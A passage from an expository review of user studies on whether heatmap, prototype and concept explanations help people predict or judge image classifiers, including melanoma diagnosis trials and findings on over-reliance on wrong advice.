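One task used the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by their background. Half of its answers in the experiment were wrong, so knowing about wolves did not help people predict them. Over the three rounds, people without heatmaps predicted about 62% of its answers and people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted about 82%, a utility of 1.34. In a second task, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by overall shape. The best heatmaps raised the accuracy of people's predictions from about 75% to 85%. In the third task, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six heatmap methods helped people predict its answers.

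Some participants got a heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. In the wolf task, they did slightly worse than people with no heatmap, so the real heatmaps must have done more than make people pay attention.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps failed to help with foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. Knowing where to look is enough when the heatmap highlights snow, but not when it highlights a fox's ears. Heatmaps were indeed less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two categories. But with only three tasks, something else about the foxes could explain the failure. A concept such as "large, pointed ears" might show users what to look for, but the experiment tested only heatmaps.

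### Noticing a wrong answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each to test whether explanations help people judge a classifier's answers. They compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that produce explanations by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions and displays it as a heatmap. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, and ProtoTree does this through a series of yes-or-no decisions. In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was right. The researchers left out the birds' names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table shows percentages for birds.

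| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people believed | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Wrong answers that people believed | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Right choice out of four, when the classifier was right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Right choice out of four, when it was wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | – | – |

People believed more than half of the wrong answers, whichever explanation they saw. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but no group judged the answers without explanations, so people may just tend to say yes. The small difference between the first two rows is more informative, because it means Grad-CAM heatmaps were almost as convincing for wrong answers as for right ones. When the classifier was wrong, people who had to pick from four of these heatmaps did no better than guessing.

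No explanation format was best in every test. In the first task, people told right answers from wrong ones best with ProtoPNet's prototypes, but they did best with Grad-CAM when they had four options and the classifier was right. Prototypes may also resemble human reasoning less than Merlin's users assumed. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same pairs, so the classifier often matched parts that people did not find alike.

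*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the tests hid the similarity values and grouped prototypes by category, though many of these classifiers don't group them that way. The objection is reasonable, and the full explanations would have been more faithful, but Kim and colleagues simplified them because pilot participants found them overwhelming. For example, ProtoTree can take ten decisions to reach a label, and participants had to make only the last two.

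Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk uses.

### Melanoma in dermatologists' terms

Specialists have tried such explanations mainly in medicine. According to *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, 17 of 26 papers on explaining skin cancer classifiers used image-based explanations, most often Grad-CAM. Only eight used text with concepts familiar to dermatologists.

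*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that looks for characteristics dermatologists use, such as "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two characteristics of melanoma, then names them and outlines them on the image. 116 clinicians judged whether lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and explanation. The first row of the table shows the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles.

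| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Agreement with the classifier (%) | – | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| Agreement when it was wrong (%) | – | 63.0 | 67.9 |

The classifier's diagnosis clearly helped, but the extra 0.9 points with the explanation could be due to chance. Yet the explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the classifier by about 18%, so it would have looked successful if only trust had been measured.

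Dermatologists share these terms but apply them differently. The researchers measured how far two lists of characteristics for the same image overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two clinicians who each name two characteristics and have one in common score 0.5. The average overlap was about the same between clinicians (0.28) as between clinicians and the classifier (0.27). When clinicians gave the same diagnosis as the classifier, their trust was only very slightly higher when the overlap was greater (a correlation of 0.09). The study didn't test explanations in unfamiliar terms, so it can't show whether the familiar vocabulary was the reason trust rose.

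*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a three-stage study in which clinicians estimated gestational age, always seeing the explanations in the last stage. Their confidence increased across the stages, although explanations did not significantly change their trust or their reliance on the model. The researchers suggest that clinicians who did not find the explanations helpful may have been more confident at the end simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

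In a later trial, explanations did improve accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images with the classifier's diagnosis, then diagnose the same images again with explanations added. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, which is slightly less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

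The researchers suggest several reasons why this trial succeeded where the earlier one had not. The classifier was more accurate, dermatologists did not also have to rate their confidence and trust, and they saw only the explanation the classifier was most confident about. A shorter explanation may well be easier to use, as Ramaswamy and colleagues' results suggest. But the dermatologists also looked at every image a second time. The researchers point out that doctors seldom remember medical images, yet a second look can help even someone who has forgotten the first.

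Smaller studies of other diseases tend to favour concepts over heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews six studies of concept explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants in six hospitals, people rated explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality as useful in 75% of cases. In one study of prostate scans, ten radiologists found heatmaps hard to understand and of no clinical use. In another, seven radiologists reported better understanding and scored scans more accurately with concepts. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters at least as much as other factors, but comparing these two prostate studies can't establish that, because they involved very few radiologists and the concept system was interactive, so the interaction may have been what helped.

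### Familiar terms and wrong advice

An explanation in familiar terms could make a classifier's wrong diagnosis more convincing, because the features it names may be present even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a harmless mole may have black dots at its edge, and seeing them might persuade a doctor that the classifier is right about melanoma. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians accepted 63% of wrong diagnoses before seeing any explanation. With explanations, the rate was about 5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so explanations may have had no effect on over-reliance, or a substantial one.

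The 2025 trial also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. When they saw explanations, they looked at an average of 22.7 points per case if they disagreed with the classifier and 16.7 if they agreed. Disagreement may have made them check more carefully, or they may just have disagreed more often about difficult cases. When the classifier was wrong, explanations did not significantly change how much they looked.

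Explanations written by language models give more reason for concern. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm. Both can occur together because a doctor who follows a good model more often will usually benefit, but will also follow it more often when it is wrong.

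*AI Consilium* also cites Jabbour and colleagues, who found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove this effect.

Explanations don't always lead to over-trust. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that they often raised clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But explanations sometimes increased acceptance of wrong advice, and individual clinicians often couldn't tell which recommendations to trust. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance and similar biases to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring.

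### Useful without being faithful

Colin and colleagues found no sign that more faithful explanations are more useful for predicting a classifier's answers. Heatmaps that did well when tested by erasing the important pixels were, if anything, slightly less useful to people. Flaws in this test may be part of the reason. But a faithful heatmap can also be too complicated to learn from, and a less faithful one can still help people predict the classifier if it points to a cue that happens to accompany the real one. If every zebra in a survey stands in dry grass, someone who wrongly thinks the classifier relies on grass will predict its answers well until a zebra appears on bare earth.

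Preference is an even weaker guide. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one classifier's label "hockey arena" twice, using the same method but two collections of labelled photographs. The most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. Most people would surely prefer the first list, regardless of which concepts the classifier had used.

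An explanation can become more useful while its connection to the answer becomes weaker, as happened with the two melanoma classifiers. The 2024 version used a rule to derive the diagnosis from the characteristics, although leakage could still have made a characteristic's name misleading. For the 2025 version, Chanda and colleagues gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the characteristics so that it could also learn from unannotated images. Both outputs use the same internal features, but the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the characteristics. "Black dots at the edge" may be true of the lesion and remind a dermatologist what to check, even if the classifier reached its diagnosis in some other way.

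Zednik argued that whether this matters depends on who is asking. A dermatologist treating a patient can benefit from any accurate observation about the lesion, but someone deciding whether the classifier is safe in another hospital needs to know what its diagnoses depend on. A trial could separate the two benefits by showing some dermatologists accurate characteristics that a human expert had chosen without seeing the classifier's output. If those helped as much as the classifier's explanations, the explanations would have improved diagnosis by drawing attention to the lesion rather than by revealing how the classifier works.
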